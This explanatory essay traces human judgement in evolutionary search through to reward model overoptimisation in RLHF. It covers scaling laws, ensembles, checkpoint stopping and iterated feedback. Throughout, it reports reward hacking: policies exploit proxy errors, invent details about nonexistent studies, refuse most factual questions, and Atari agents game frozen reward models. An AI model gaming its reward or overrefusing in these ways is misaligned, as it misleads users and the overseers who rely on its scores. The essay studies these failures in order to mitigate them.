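According to Takagi, interactive evolution has also produced designs for concrete arch dams and suspension bridges. A user comparing two drawings can pick the more graceful bridge but can't see how much weight either would carry. Without a calculation of that weight, nobody will know whether the user's choices favour weak bridges, strong ones or neither.

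Takagi describes work by Poli and colleagues that used people's visual judgements to evolve filters for brain scans and heart ultrasounds. A doctor can judge well whether an image is easy to read, but a filter could also smooth away a small lesion, and a doctor who saw only the filtered image might never notice. Running the filter on scans with known lesions would show whether it removes them.

Sims had already dealt with a property that users could not see, the time the computer took to draw a picture. His program estimated the drawing time of every new formula and discarded the slow ones before display, so users could not breed from them even if they would have liked the pictures.

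Boschetti and Takagi combined human choice with measurement in a problem from geology. Small variations in gravity at the surface can reveal dense rocks underground. A computer can calculate the misfit, which is the difference between the measured gravity and the gravity that a proposed arrangement of rocks would produce. Many arrangements match the measurements well but make no geological sense. It takes an expert to recognise these, but the expert cannot judge the misfit by eye.

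In one experiment, a program bred arrangements of three rectangular blocks of dense rock. The user looked at a two-dimensional map of the candidates, coloured by misfit, and pointed to a place that looked promising. The program made a new candidate there and calculated its misfit in the usual way. In all eight pairs of runs, the run with the user's help ended with the lower misfit. If the help made no difference, this would happen by luck about once in 256 attempts. The gains were modest: misfits ranged from 0.21 to 0.50 without help, and help lowered them by 0.01 to 0.08. The best arrangements from the two methods looked about equally good, so the person could not have told which method did better without the calculation.

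A bad guess does little harm in this system, because the new candidate gets a poor misfit and soon disappears. But the experiment tested whether people can help a search find high scores, not whether they can correct a misleading score. Boschetti and Takagi proposed a version for correcting misleading scores, in which geophysicists would also see the arrangements themselves and reject unrealistic ones.

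Their second experiment shows why that would be useful. When they let the blocks differ in density, a light block near the surface had almost the same effect on gravity as a smaller, denser block farther down. The searches with and without a user each got one block wrong in this way. An expert who knows the area might rule out some of these mistakes, but where both versions are geologically plausible, drilling is needed to tell them apart.

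A person can also step in only occasionally. Takagi describes a program that evolved rules for classifying flaws in stainless steel and used human judgement once every 100 generations. The rules changed greatly at generations 100 and 200, when the person intervened, and reportedly worked well on noisy data. Intervening this rarely saves a great deal of effort, but if 100 generations of automatic selection have spread the same fault through every surviving candidate, the person has no sound candidate to pick.

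### Replacing the tired user with a learned rater

Sims suggested storing users' choices and building a system that could learn from them what makes an image successful. Such a system would never tire. Several groups tried to build one during the 1990s, producing small forerunners of today's reward models, but most of the results were disappointing.

The rater may have been merely inaccurate, with scattered errors that gave the search little guidance, or the search may have exploited the rater by finding candidates whose high scores came from its errors. To tell these apart, people could rate samples from different stages of an automated run. If the search was exploiting the rater, the rater's scores would keep rising while people's ratings eventually fell. If the rater was merely inaccurate, people's ratings would rise slowly or stay flat.

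In *Towards Automated Artificial Evolution for Computer-generated Images*, Baluja, Pomerleau and Jochem (1994) trained neural networks of five different designs to learn a user's preferences among pictures in the tradition of Sims, then used those preferences to evolve new images. They aimed for attractive pictures like those the user had bred by hand, and reported both successes and shortcomings. Part of the difficulty comes from that goal, because Sims had seen completely unexpected kinds of images emerge, and a network trained on past favourites has little basis for scoring something new. An optimiser could easily start exploiting the network's errors on such images, but a mixed result is just as likely if the network was only guessing about them.

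The evidence from jazz points more clearly to inaccuracy. Biles, Anderson and Loggi (1996), in *Neural network fitness functions for a musical IGA*, trained a network on melodies that people had rated in GenJam sessions, and reported that the approach had failed. In his 2004 tutorial, Biles wrote that neural networks seldom work as musical raters because they seldom generalise beyond their examples, the features they use miss what matters in the music, and they ignore context. Ignoring context could be enough to make the method fail. The same bar may sound fresh after one phrase and tedious after another, but a network that receives only the bar has to give it the same score both times. More training would not fix that, and the results could be poor even if evolution never exploited the network's errors.

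*GP-Music* (Johanson and Poli, 1998) provides the most useful comparison between human ratings and a learned substitute. People rated short tunes, and their ratings guided the evolution and provided training data for a network that could rate tunes in their place. Runs with a person used 20 tunes over 10 generations, or 200 evaluations. Runs with the network could be as large as 500 tunes over 50 generations, or 25,000 evaluations. The best tunes from the automated runs were pleasant, but generally not as nice as those that people had bred.

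Ordinary inaccuracy in the network's ratings could explain this result without exploitation. A rough model ignores breeding and assumes that each run picks the best of many random tunes, whose quality follows a normal distribution. If a person judges 200 tunes without error, the winner is on average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. If the network judges 25,000 tunes with independent, normally distributed errors that have the same standard deviation as quality, its winner averages 2.9. With errors one and a half times as wide, the average drops to 2.3. A moderately bad rater can therefore cancel out the advantage of a search more than a hundred times as large, even if nothing systematically fools it. The automated tunes were also still pleasant, which counts against severe exploitation, although the runs may have found some harmless tricks.

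The task was also very simple. Biles points out that every note in GP-Music had the same length, and that the network trained on scores from 1 to 100 "worked less badly" than the alternative based on comparing pairs. Today's reward models learn mostly from comparisons, but from far more of them, so this result is weak evidence about which kind of rating is better in general.

*Induction and Recapitulation of Deep Musical Structure* (Spector and Alpern, 1995) comes closer to a case of exploitation. Spector and Alpern evolved programs that answered a short jazz melody with another. Their first automatic critic used rules from a jazz textbook, such as a balance between familiar and novel notes. Spector describes a later critic as a three-layer neural network trained on a small set of melodies by the saxophonist Charlie Parker. Its training data was music that people admired and included no human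 ratings of the programs' output.

A bibliographer's note on Spector and Alpern records that the high-scoring music did not "appeal artistically to the author", and that the same had been true of their earlier work. One would expect high scores for unappealing music if the programs had exploited flaws in the critic. A network trained on only a few Parker melodies could give very inaccurate scores to the strange music that a random program might produce. Biles adds that combining the rules with the network worked best, which would make sense if the rules rejected some of the music that the network scored too highly.

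But the critic may have been unreliable before evolution began selecting for high scores. A melody can resemble a few Parker melodies without being good, and a critic that cannot distinguish good jazz from bad would also give high scores to unappealing music. Exploitation would be the better explanation if the critic's scores matched jazz musicians' judgments of ordinary melodies but were too high for evolved ones.

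In engineering tasks, differences between users added another source of error. Kamalian, Yeh and colleagues (2006), in *Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, worked on the design of a resonating mass for a micromachine, a tiny part that vibrates. How fast it vibrates depends on its mass and stiffness, which can be calculated, but people also scored the designs. Four simple rules predicted a user's score 77% of the time on average, which the researchers equated with a 51% reduction in human effort.

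They also tried four machine-learning methods, which did well on validation tests but failed to match the simple rules on data from the test users, because people scored the designs so differently. These predictors failed on new users even without a search exploiting their errors. The experiment also measured how well the predictors matched people's scores, not whether people had chosen better resonators. Testing that would require simulating or building the designs and comparing their performance.

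More capable networks have narrowed the gap with human listeners but have not closed it. *Using Recurrent Neural Networks to Judge Fitness in Musical Genetic Algorithms* (2017) compares human listeners with recurrent networks, which process a melody in sequence, in a system based on GenJam. The networks could judge melodies in the listener's place but still had many weaknesses. Separately, researchers have since directly measured the behaviour of much larger reward models under strong optimisation.

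Biles eventually removed both the listener and the rater. In his 2004 version, GenJam starts with 16 four-bar licks from a published collection and recombines them to fill the rest of its population. During a performance, it also borrows from what the human soloist plays. Biles reasoned that if the generator is good enough, nothing needs to be tested. This works for a program that only has to play acceptable jazz, because nearly everything it can produce is acceptable. However, a listener who dislikes the result can no longer train the program to do better.

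### Same picture, different network

Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures, took another approach to fatigue. A visitor could start from a picture someone else had bred, so no single person had to breed a line for hundreds of generations. The pictures came from small neural networks that computed the colour of each point from its position, much like Sims's formulas.

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared some of these networks with others that they had trained by gradient descent to draw the same pictures. Gradient descent, the standard method of training a neural network, repeatedly adjusts the connections to reduce the error. The pictures looked the same, but the networks differed greatly inside. In the network that people had bred to draw a skull, changing a single connection could open or close the mouth without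 affecting the rest of the skull. Similar changes to the trained network tended to distort the picture in less meaningful ways. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation "fractured", because it draws related parts separately, and "entangled", because it mixes up parts that should be independent.

A person who saw only the two skulls would have no reason to prefer either network, so judging the finished picture does not select for the hidden difference between them. Yet the networks that came out of human selection were better organised. A plausible explanation is that people also judge a parent by its offspring. If a network keeps the mouth separate from the eyes, a random change is more likely to produce another recognisable face. Visitors are then more likely to find offspring they like and continue that line, so over a few generations they respond to the effects of an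 organisation they never see.

The comparison does not establish that the human choices were responsible, because the networks differed in other ways that could have affected the result. Picbreeder's networks started small and grew by mutation, while the others had a fixed size and learned by gradient descent. Picbreeder's visitors could also follow whatever looked interesting, whereas the other networks were trained from the start to reproduce a finished picture. To isolate the human contribution, researchers could keep Picbreeder's method of mutation and let a program choose the parents, either at random or by how different their pictures are from earlier ones. They could also ask people to breed towards a fixed target.

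Even if the explanation is right, it covers only hidden properties that affect how the offspring look. A user can notice that a network is poorly organised if it keeps producing ugly variations. But a bridge design that is too weak may have offspring that are just as weak and look just as graceful, so the user would not notice the problem however many generations they saw.

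## Optimising against a fixed model of human judgement

The groups that trained networks on musical ratings in the 1990s could not tell whether evolution had exploited the network or the network had simply predicted ratings poorly. Having people rate outputs from every stage of a search would show which had happened, but this requires many judgements because successive stages often differ only slightly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) avoided the need for these judgements by using a second, larger reward model in place of human raters.

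### A large model in place of the human

The larger model, which they call the "gold" model, has 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. It is the reward model that Ouyang and colleagues had trained on their contractors' rankings. In the experiment its score counts as the true objective, and the work goes as follows:

1. A policy writes pairs of answers to the same prompts.
2. The gold model scores both answers, and the one with the higher score counts as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which the researchers held back 10,000 for testing.
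3. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learn from the comparisons. These are the proxies.
4. Best-of-n or reinforcement learning searches for answers that one of the proxies scores highly. The proxy never changes during the search.
5. The gold model scores the answers that the search finds. The optimiser never receives these scores.

With both optimisers, the gold score at first rose along with the proxy's score. Later it fell while the proxy's score kept rising.

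### The shape of the curve

Gao and colleagues measured how far the optimiser had moved the policy by d = √KL, the square root of the KL divergence. They set the average gold reward of the starting policy to zero and fitted one law for each optimiser:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how steeply the gold reward rises, and β sets how soon it starts to fall. (This β is not the weight of the KL penalty, which is also written β.) With best-of-n, both changed with the size of the reward model, but with reinforcement learning, a single α fitted reward models of every size and only β changed.

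For best-of-n, d can be calculated from the number of draws, n, using KL = log n − (n − 1)/n. This formula gives an upper limit on the KL divergence, which is close enough for policies that rarely repeat an answer. If a policy always gives the same answer, drawing more answers changes nothing and the KL divergence stays at zero. The table shows the best-of-n law with the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25.

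| Draws (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

The gold reward peaks at α²/(4β) = 1 when d = α/(2β) = 2, and returns to its starting level at d = 4. Reaching the peak takes 147 draws and reaching d = 4 takes 24 million, so with these values it would be hard to do serious damage with best-of-n. Reinforcement learning isn't limited in this way because each step starts from where the last one ended. Without a KL penalty, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

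The law for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance, whereas the law for best-of-n returns to its starting level at twice its own peak distance. The reinforcement learning law cannot be right very close to the start, because its slope there would be infinite.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law from data on up to 1,000 draws, then used it to correctly predict the results for up to 60,000. They chose the form of the reinforcement learning law after seeing all the data, so its good fit is weaker evidence for it.

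Gao and colleagues think this fall comes mainly from answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For instance, if the longer answer was better in every training comparison, the reward model will keep giving longer answers higher scores long after extra length has stopped helping. Independent, normally distributed errors would not produce the fall.

### Labels, size, ensembles and the KL penalty

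More labels raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons barely helped, giving a test loss of 0.684, against 0.693 for guessing. A single pass over 8,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.655.

Larger reward models had a smaller β with both optimisers. In the invented example, halving β to 0.125 moves the peak from d = 2 to d = 4 and doubles its height. Increasing the policy's size from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters barely changed the KL divergence at which gold reward peaked, although the larger policy started from a better position and gained less.

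In these runs, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, with or without a KL penalty, so the penalty only stopped the policy earlier on the same curve. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with ensembles, groups of reward models that score the same output. They trained five reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. In another version, they flipped 25% of the labels, about as often as human raters disagree. One badly inflated score can still give a bad output a high average, so they also tried two more cautious rules, taking the lowest score and subtracting a penalty from the average when the scores differ.

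With either cautious rule, best-of-n showed no overoptimisation up to 12,500 draws, the largest number tested. Simple averaging led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. With a single reward model, preventing it required a weight of 0.2, which lowered the gold reward considerably.

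That was encouraging, but an ensemble can catch only the errors that its members do not share. Reward models that differ only in their random seeds have the same training data and underlying language model, so they probably share many errors.

Later reports are less favourable to ensembles of reward models. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites evidence that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it, and adds that organisations typically train only one reward model per domain because of the cost. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on the lower of two scores from reward models built on different language models. Two other language models, acting as judges, preferred its answers to the starting policy's 61.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% for a policy trained on just one of the reward models. The answers of the policy trained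 on both had also become long, so both reward models may have overrated length. Training with a length penalty gave a still lower rate of 60.4%.

Coste and colleagues evaluated their policies mainly with the gold model that had labelled the training data, whereas Wang, Du and colleagues used judges that had supplied none of the labels. An ensemble could therefore copy the gold model well and still lead to answers that another judge rates lower.

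### What the 2026 experiments revise

The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms train the policy on the comparisons themselves, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the law for reinforcement learning also fits their results, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about equally well, so the general shape is better established than either formula.

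Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. In a simplified model with normally distributed gold rewards, they prove that

gain in gold reward ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where K is the KL divergence that the policy may use, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of the gold rewards, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

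The second limit comes from a counting argument. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. Even someone who knew which of these was best would gain only as much as the best of 2pM random draws exceeds the average. That gain grows with the square root of log(2pM). Once K exceeds log(2pM), moving the policy farther cannot raise the limit, because the comparisons contain no information about the other answers.

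To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the best number of draws, up to 8,192. With the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 99.0% for log M and 57.1% for M. The advantage of √log M over log M was clearer with the larger proxies. The trend also held when noise reversed a third of the labels.

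Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 multiplies the labelling cost by 500 but raises √log M by only 40%. The result also suggests a rule for how hard to optimise. Ten times as many comparisons justify adding about 2.3 to the KL divergence, which for best-of-n means roughly ten times as many draws. Nobody has yet tested the rule on human preferences or on policies trained by reinforcement learning. Aouad and colleagues leave both tests to future work.

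Other recent work asks whether best-of-n has to decline at all. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, sort the answers to a prompt by their scores. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of answers at position u, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. Then

average quality of best-of-n = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n · u^(n−1) du

As n grows, the factor n · u^(n−1) shifts almost all of the weight to the top of the ranking. At 64 draws, the top 1% of answers get 47% of the weight. More draws can therefore make the result worse only if Q decreases somewhere, so that answers with higher scores are on average worse than those just below them. A flaw confined to the top 1% will hardly show until n approaches 100, and it may barely affect the reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs.

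Gui and colleagues looked for such flaws in 65 combinations of 13 reward models and five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 answers per prompt. The top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average in only six combinations, all of which involved writing short programs. One reward model did best with two answers to choose from, and had lost 5.9 percentage points of correctness by the time there were 32. Three others lowered correctness as soon as there was more than one answer. One of these was Nemotron-340B, which lost 7.6 points despite its 340 billion parameters, so a large reward model can still have such flaws.

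This shows that declines are uncommon at modest numbers of draws, but it does not contradict the earlier curves. At 32 draws the KL divergence is only about 2.5, where the invented curve in the table is still rising.

Overoptimisation has also looked milder in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. In experiments by Wang, Du and colleagues, with policies and reward models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, the gold reward levelled off instead of collapsing. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in gold reward. More labels also helped here. With best-of-64, the unmatched share fell from 42% for reward models trained on 5,000 pairs to 17% for those trained on 80,000.

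Behaviour can still change markedly while the average stays level. Policies trained against one of the reward models invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of test questions, up from 83% to 95% before training. Policies trained against another learned to avoid answering, which anyone who asked them a few questions would notice. One left 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 21% before training, and typically explained how to look up the answer instead.

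The true reward does not always rise before it falls. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) analyses a small model in which every probability is known exactly. When the proxy overrates outputs that are initially rare, the true reward climbs from 0.31 to 0.67 and then drops to 0.40. When the proxy's largest error concerns an output that is already common, the true reward falls from the start, with both best-of-n and a more flexible optimiser.

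### Judging checkpoints and stopping near the peak

Developers can use these curves without retraining anything. They save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, during training. People can then compare each checkpoint's answers with the starting policy's on prompts kept out of training, without knowing which is which. If the checkpoints' win rate begins to fall, the developers end the run and go back to the best checkpoint. The KL penalty also limits how far the policy moves from its starting point, but developers have to set its weight beforehand, whereas judges respond to the answers the policy gives.

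The proxy's own score cannot replace this check. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models in a best-of-n test with up to 405 draws. The standard model scored its chosen answers higher than the other two scored theirs, but a separate gold model scored the standard model's choices lowest.

Stopping training in time can preserve much of a policy's quality. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a policy trained on scores from rubrics, or written lists of criteria. On a set of medical questions unlike its training data, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined over the next 360 steps while the proxy climbed to 72%. A check about every 60 steps would have found a version close to the best. The fall was steeper on science questions, at 22 points.

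The first check may have to come very early. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal reasoning answered 50% of 84 test questions correctly at step 15 of 476, 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45, while its proxy reward rose. Its KL divergence from the starting policy was still below 0.01, so anyone relying on that measure for a warning would have seen no sign of the decline.

Telling two similar checkpoints apart takes many judgements. Suppose that one checkpoint truly wins 60% of comparisons with the starting policy and another wins 57%. With 400 comparisons each, the difference between the two measured rates has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the worse checkpoint could easily come out ahead. Distinguishing them with reasonable confidence would take around 2,000 comparisons per checkpoint. However, the curve is flat near its peak, so a small panel can prevent a large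 decline even if it cannot find the exact peak. Under the best-of-n law, stopping 25% too early or too late in d loses only about 6% of the peak gain.

Anyone who picks a checkpoint this way is selecting on the measured rate. The best of ten such rates is probably partly due to luck, so it will somewhat overstate the checkpoint's performance. A fair estimate needs new prompts and preferably new judges.

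In best-of-n, limiting the number of draws is the equivalent of stopping early. Gui and colleagues used half of their labelled data to choose a limit for each combination of task and reward model, and the other half to test it. In the six bad combinations, the limit raised correctness by 9.2 percentage points over always drawing 32 answers. Across all 65 combinations, the gain was 0.9 points, since most needed no limit. Their labels came from automatic checks of correctness, but people could provide them instead. From 32 answers to each prompt, they would judge the four with the highest scores and four chosen at random. If the top four were no better than the random four, more draws would not be worthwhile.

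These experiments used gold models or answer keys to detect the decline. Any claim about how reliably people would detect it from checkpoint to checkpoint is an inference from these results. Stopping training only finds the best policy that a given reward model can lead to. If the gold reward falls from the first step, that is the starting policy. A higher peak requires a better reward model, which may mean retraining it on new labels.

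### A judge that is right by definition

The gold model cannot be wrong in these experiments, because whichever answer it scores higher counts as better. The curves therefore measure errors in copying a judge and leave out the judge's own errors. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work and give the example of labellers who choose answers that only appear to match what they want.

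One example from the experiment shows how the proxy's errors in copying the gold model differ from the gold model's own errors. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 gave the answer "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. Best-of-100 gave a tornado, which the proxy scored much higher than the sponge and the gold model much lower, at −0.34. The experiment counts this as an error in copying. Best-of-30,000 produced a sentence about a pothole as a structural weakness that lets water through, which the gold model scored at 0.55. Most people would say that the sponge is the only good answer, but the experiment counts the pothole as an improvement because the gold model scored it higher.

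The design probably underestimates even the copying errors it measures. Gao and colleagues say it gives only a lower bound on overoptimisation, and that the underestimate is likely to grow as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. A human judge differs from any reward model far more than two versions of GPT-3 differ from each other.

When real people judge the checkpoints in place of the gold model, they can catch the reward model's failures to predict their judgements, but their own errors shift the point at which they stop. In the invented curve used earlier, true quality is d(1 − 0.25d) and peaks at d = 2. Suppose that the answers also become more polished as training proceeds, and that this adds 0.25d to the judges' approval without making the answers better. Approval then peaks at d = 2.5, where 94% of the best gain remains. If polish adds a full d instead, the judges would stop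 at d = 4, where their approval peaks but the policy is no better than the one they started with.

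## Correcting the reward model with fresh human judgements

Stopping a run near its peak gets the most out of a reward model but leaves the model's errors in place. To correct them, developers need fresh judgements of the outputs that the policy has learned to produce. The process is a loop:

1. The policy trains against the reward model and comes to rely on an exploit.
2. People compare samples of the new outputs and mark the exploit down.
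3. Developers refit the reward model with the new comparisons included.
4. The policy trains again on the refitted model's scores.

In an invented example, the starting policy produces one exploit for every ten good answers, and the reward model scores the exploit 2 points higher. Training with a KL penalty of weight β = 1 multiplies the ratio of exploits to good answers by e², so exploits rise from 9% of answers to 42%. People then compare exploits with good answers and prefer the good answer nine times in ten. Given enough of these comparisons, the refitted model will score the exploit log 9, or about 2.2 points, below a good answer. Training again from the same starting policy divides the starting ratio by nine, so one pass of correction cuts exploits from 42% of answers to about 1%.

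According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers of production systems rarely run RLHF just once and instead keep updating the comparisons, the reward model and the evaluation prompts.

### Labels gathered before and during training

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, ran the loop continuously on simulated robots and Atari video games. Raters watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and picked the better one, typically in three to five seconds. Meanwhile, the researchers kept refitting the reward model to all the comparisons so far and training the policy on its latest scores. They halved the rate of labelling each time the training time doubled, so each doubling received about as many labels as the one before. Most tasks required between 15 minutes and five hours of a person's time. A simulated robot learned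 to do backflips, which had no ready-made reward, from 900 comparisons made in under an hour.

The researchers then tried gathering all the labels at the start, and the agents trained this way did poorly. In Pong, they sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. A program that knew the true reward supplied the labels in this comparison, so careless raters cannot explain the failure. Christiano and colleagues attribute it to the change in the agent's behaviour during training, which meant the reward model captured only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player presumably misses most balls and rarely wins a point, so the reward model would learn much more about missing than about scoring from early clips.

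A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) ran a stricter test in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained agents on nine games with up to 6,800 labels, most of them spread over the run. They then froze the reward model from the most successful run of each game and trained a new agent against it. Having a finished reward model from the first step should have made learning easier, but the new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained with continuing feedback. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse, and the predicted reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed.

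Those frozen models had already been through the whole feedback loop with one agent, but a second agent still found errors that the first had not exploited. A reward model that is safe for one policy can therefore be unsafe for the next. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the feedback was frozen. With continuing feedback, the score sometimes fell temporarily as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy, but it recovered.

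This is the best direct evidence that fresh feedback corrects exploits. But it comes from games in which the score defines good performance, and mostly from simulated labels, so the agents could hardly have fooled the judge.

### Four rounds with a language model

Language models usually go through the loop in separate rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared several ways of carrying work over from one round to the next. In each of four rounds, a policy with 410 million parameters wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public benchmark for research on simulated human feedback. A gold model with 7 billion parameters picked the better answer, in place of a human labeller. The researchers then trained a new proxy with 70 million parameters on these choices and trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps, with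 a very weak KL penalty. They used eight random seeds in most cases.

| Carried over | Options | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Pool all rounds; sample from every round; keep only the newest | Pooling did best |
| Reward models | Use the newest; average the scores; take the lowest score; average the networks' weights | Little difference with the small proxies |
| Policy | Restart from the starting policy; start part of the way back; continue from the last policy | Restarting was most reliable |

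Overoptimisation shrank from round to round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at that divergence, however the researchers combined the comparisons, as long as the policy restarted each round. But improvements levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four under every combination of choices. At high KL divergence, the spread of the proxy's scores still drifted away from the spread of the gold scores.

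Pooling gives the last reward model 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000, and more labels reduce overoptimisation even when they are all old. But the reward models trained only on the newest 1,000 comparisons also did far better in the fourth round than in the first. They had the same number of labels in both rounds, so the improvement must have come from labelling more recent outputs. Pooling probably helps further because it keeps the labels on earlier exploits, which a model trained only on the latest outputs might start to overrate again.

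Continuing from the last policy was the only choice that could ruin a run. Those policies overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, with average gold scores at or below zero in the third and fourth. Policies that restarted, using the same method of sampling comparisons, improved every time. Restarting discards only the policy's training, so the reward model keeps what it has learned from people. Starting from partway back helped on average but did not rescue the worst runs.

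Even then, the rounds are not guaranteed to converge. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem that repeated retraining converges steadily if, among other conditions, a small change in a model causes only a small change in the data it receives next. Reinforcement learning generally violates that condition, because a slight change in the reward can make a very different policy optimal. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), which also uses simulated feedback, reports that earlier algorithms for continuous updating collapsed after some number of batches, even though they had labels on current outputs throughout.

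Some methods refit the reward model without new human judgements. For example, *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates it during training on the policy's latest answers, sorted into good and bad by the reward model's own scores. This may keep the scores better calibrated as the answers change. But if the reward model confidently overrates an exploit, the update is likely to reinforce the error.

### What the loop needs

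Refitting the reward model on fresh human judgements removes an exploit only if the exploit appears in the outputs that people see, they recognise it as bad, and the refitted model generalises their judgements correctly.

Optimisation makes exploits that earn high reward common, so they are more likely to appear in the outputs people compare. Ibarz and colleagues observe that people can mark down an exploit as soon as it makes up a noticeable part of the agent's behaviour. However, a comparison gives direct evidence about the exploit only if exactly one of the two outputs contains it. If a share q of the policy's outputs contain the exploit, a random pair meets this condition with probability 2q(1 − q). The table gives the expected number of such pairs in 1,000, both for random pairs and for pairs that match each output with one from a reference policy that never uses the exploit.

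| Share of outputs with the exploit | Both outputs from the policy | One output from a reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | 1 |
| 1% | 20 | 10 |
| 50% | 500 | 500 |
| 99% | 20 | 990 |
| 99.9% | 2 | 999 |

Fresh labels are nearly useless against an exploit that already dominates the agent's behaviour. If every clip of Pong shows a rally, raters can never prefer a clip in which the agent scores. This may also partly explain why Wolf's continued policies could not recover, since long optimisation had left their behaviour with little variety.

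A sample of 1,000 pairs contains 2,000 outputs, and it will miss a fault that affects one output in 10,000 about 82% of the time. That matters little if the fault is a clumsy sentence, but a great deal if it is a dangerous instruction. Sampling can also miss rare good outputs. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) notes that if a policy gives the best answer a very small probability, ordinary sampling may never produce it, and then nobody can reward it.

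People must also recognise the exploit. Suppose that in the first example they chose it over good answers 55% of the time. The refitted model would score it 0.2 points above good answers instead of 2, and exploits would fall from 42% of answers to 11%. Refitting would correct most of the reward model's error but also copy the judges' own, so exploits would stay above the initial 9%. With a KL penalty a tenth as strong, that small error would raise exploits above 40% again.

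In Ibarz's experiments, human contractors did about as well as simulated labels in most of the games, but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The contractors were told to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but they tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This produced "reward pits" in which the agent repeated the same fruitless movements. The contractors also penalised dying in Montezuma's Revenge, although dying does not lower the game's score.

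Finally, the refitted reward model has to generalise from the judged pairs to outputs that nobody has judged. A comparison shows which answer people preferred but not which feature decided it. If people mark down several answers with invented references, the model may learn to penalise invented references, all references or just long answers. Either of the last two would remove the exploit but create a new fault. Developers can check for this by holding back two sets of comparisons, one with new examples of the exploit and one with legitimate answers that resemble it. A good repair lowers the scores of the exploits without changing those of the legitimate answers.

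### Choosing which outputs to label

Labels cost money, so it makes sense to collect them where the reward model is most likely to be wrong. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked people about the clips for which the models' predictions differed most. In some tasks this did worse than picking clips at random, and Ibarz and colleagues found no improvement when they tried it.

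Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, look instead for conflicts between the reward model and the starting policy. For each prompt they draw eight answers and compute

conflict = | standardised reward − standardised log-probability |

where standardising means subtracting the average for that prompt and dividing by the standard deviation. The score is high when the reward model loves an answer that the policy would hardly ever give, or dislikes one that the policy favours. The method also checks whether the two rank the eight answers differently overall. Prompts that pass both thresholds go to the judges, and the developers refit the reward model on the verdicts before training the policy.

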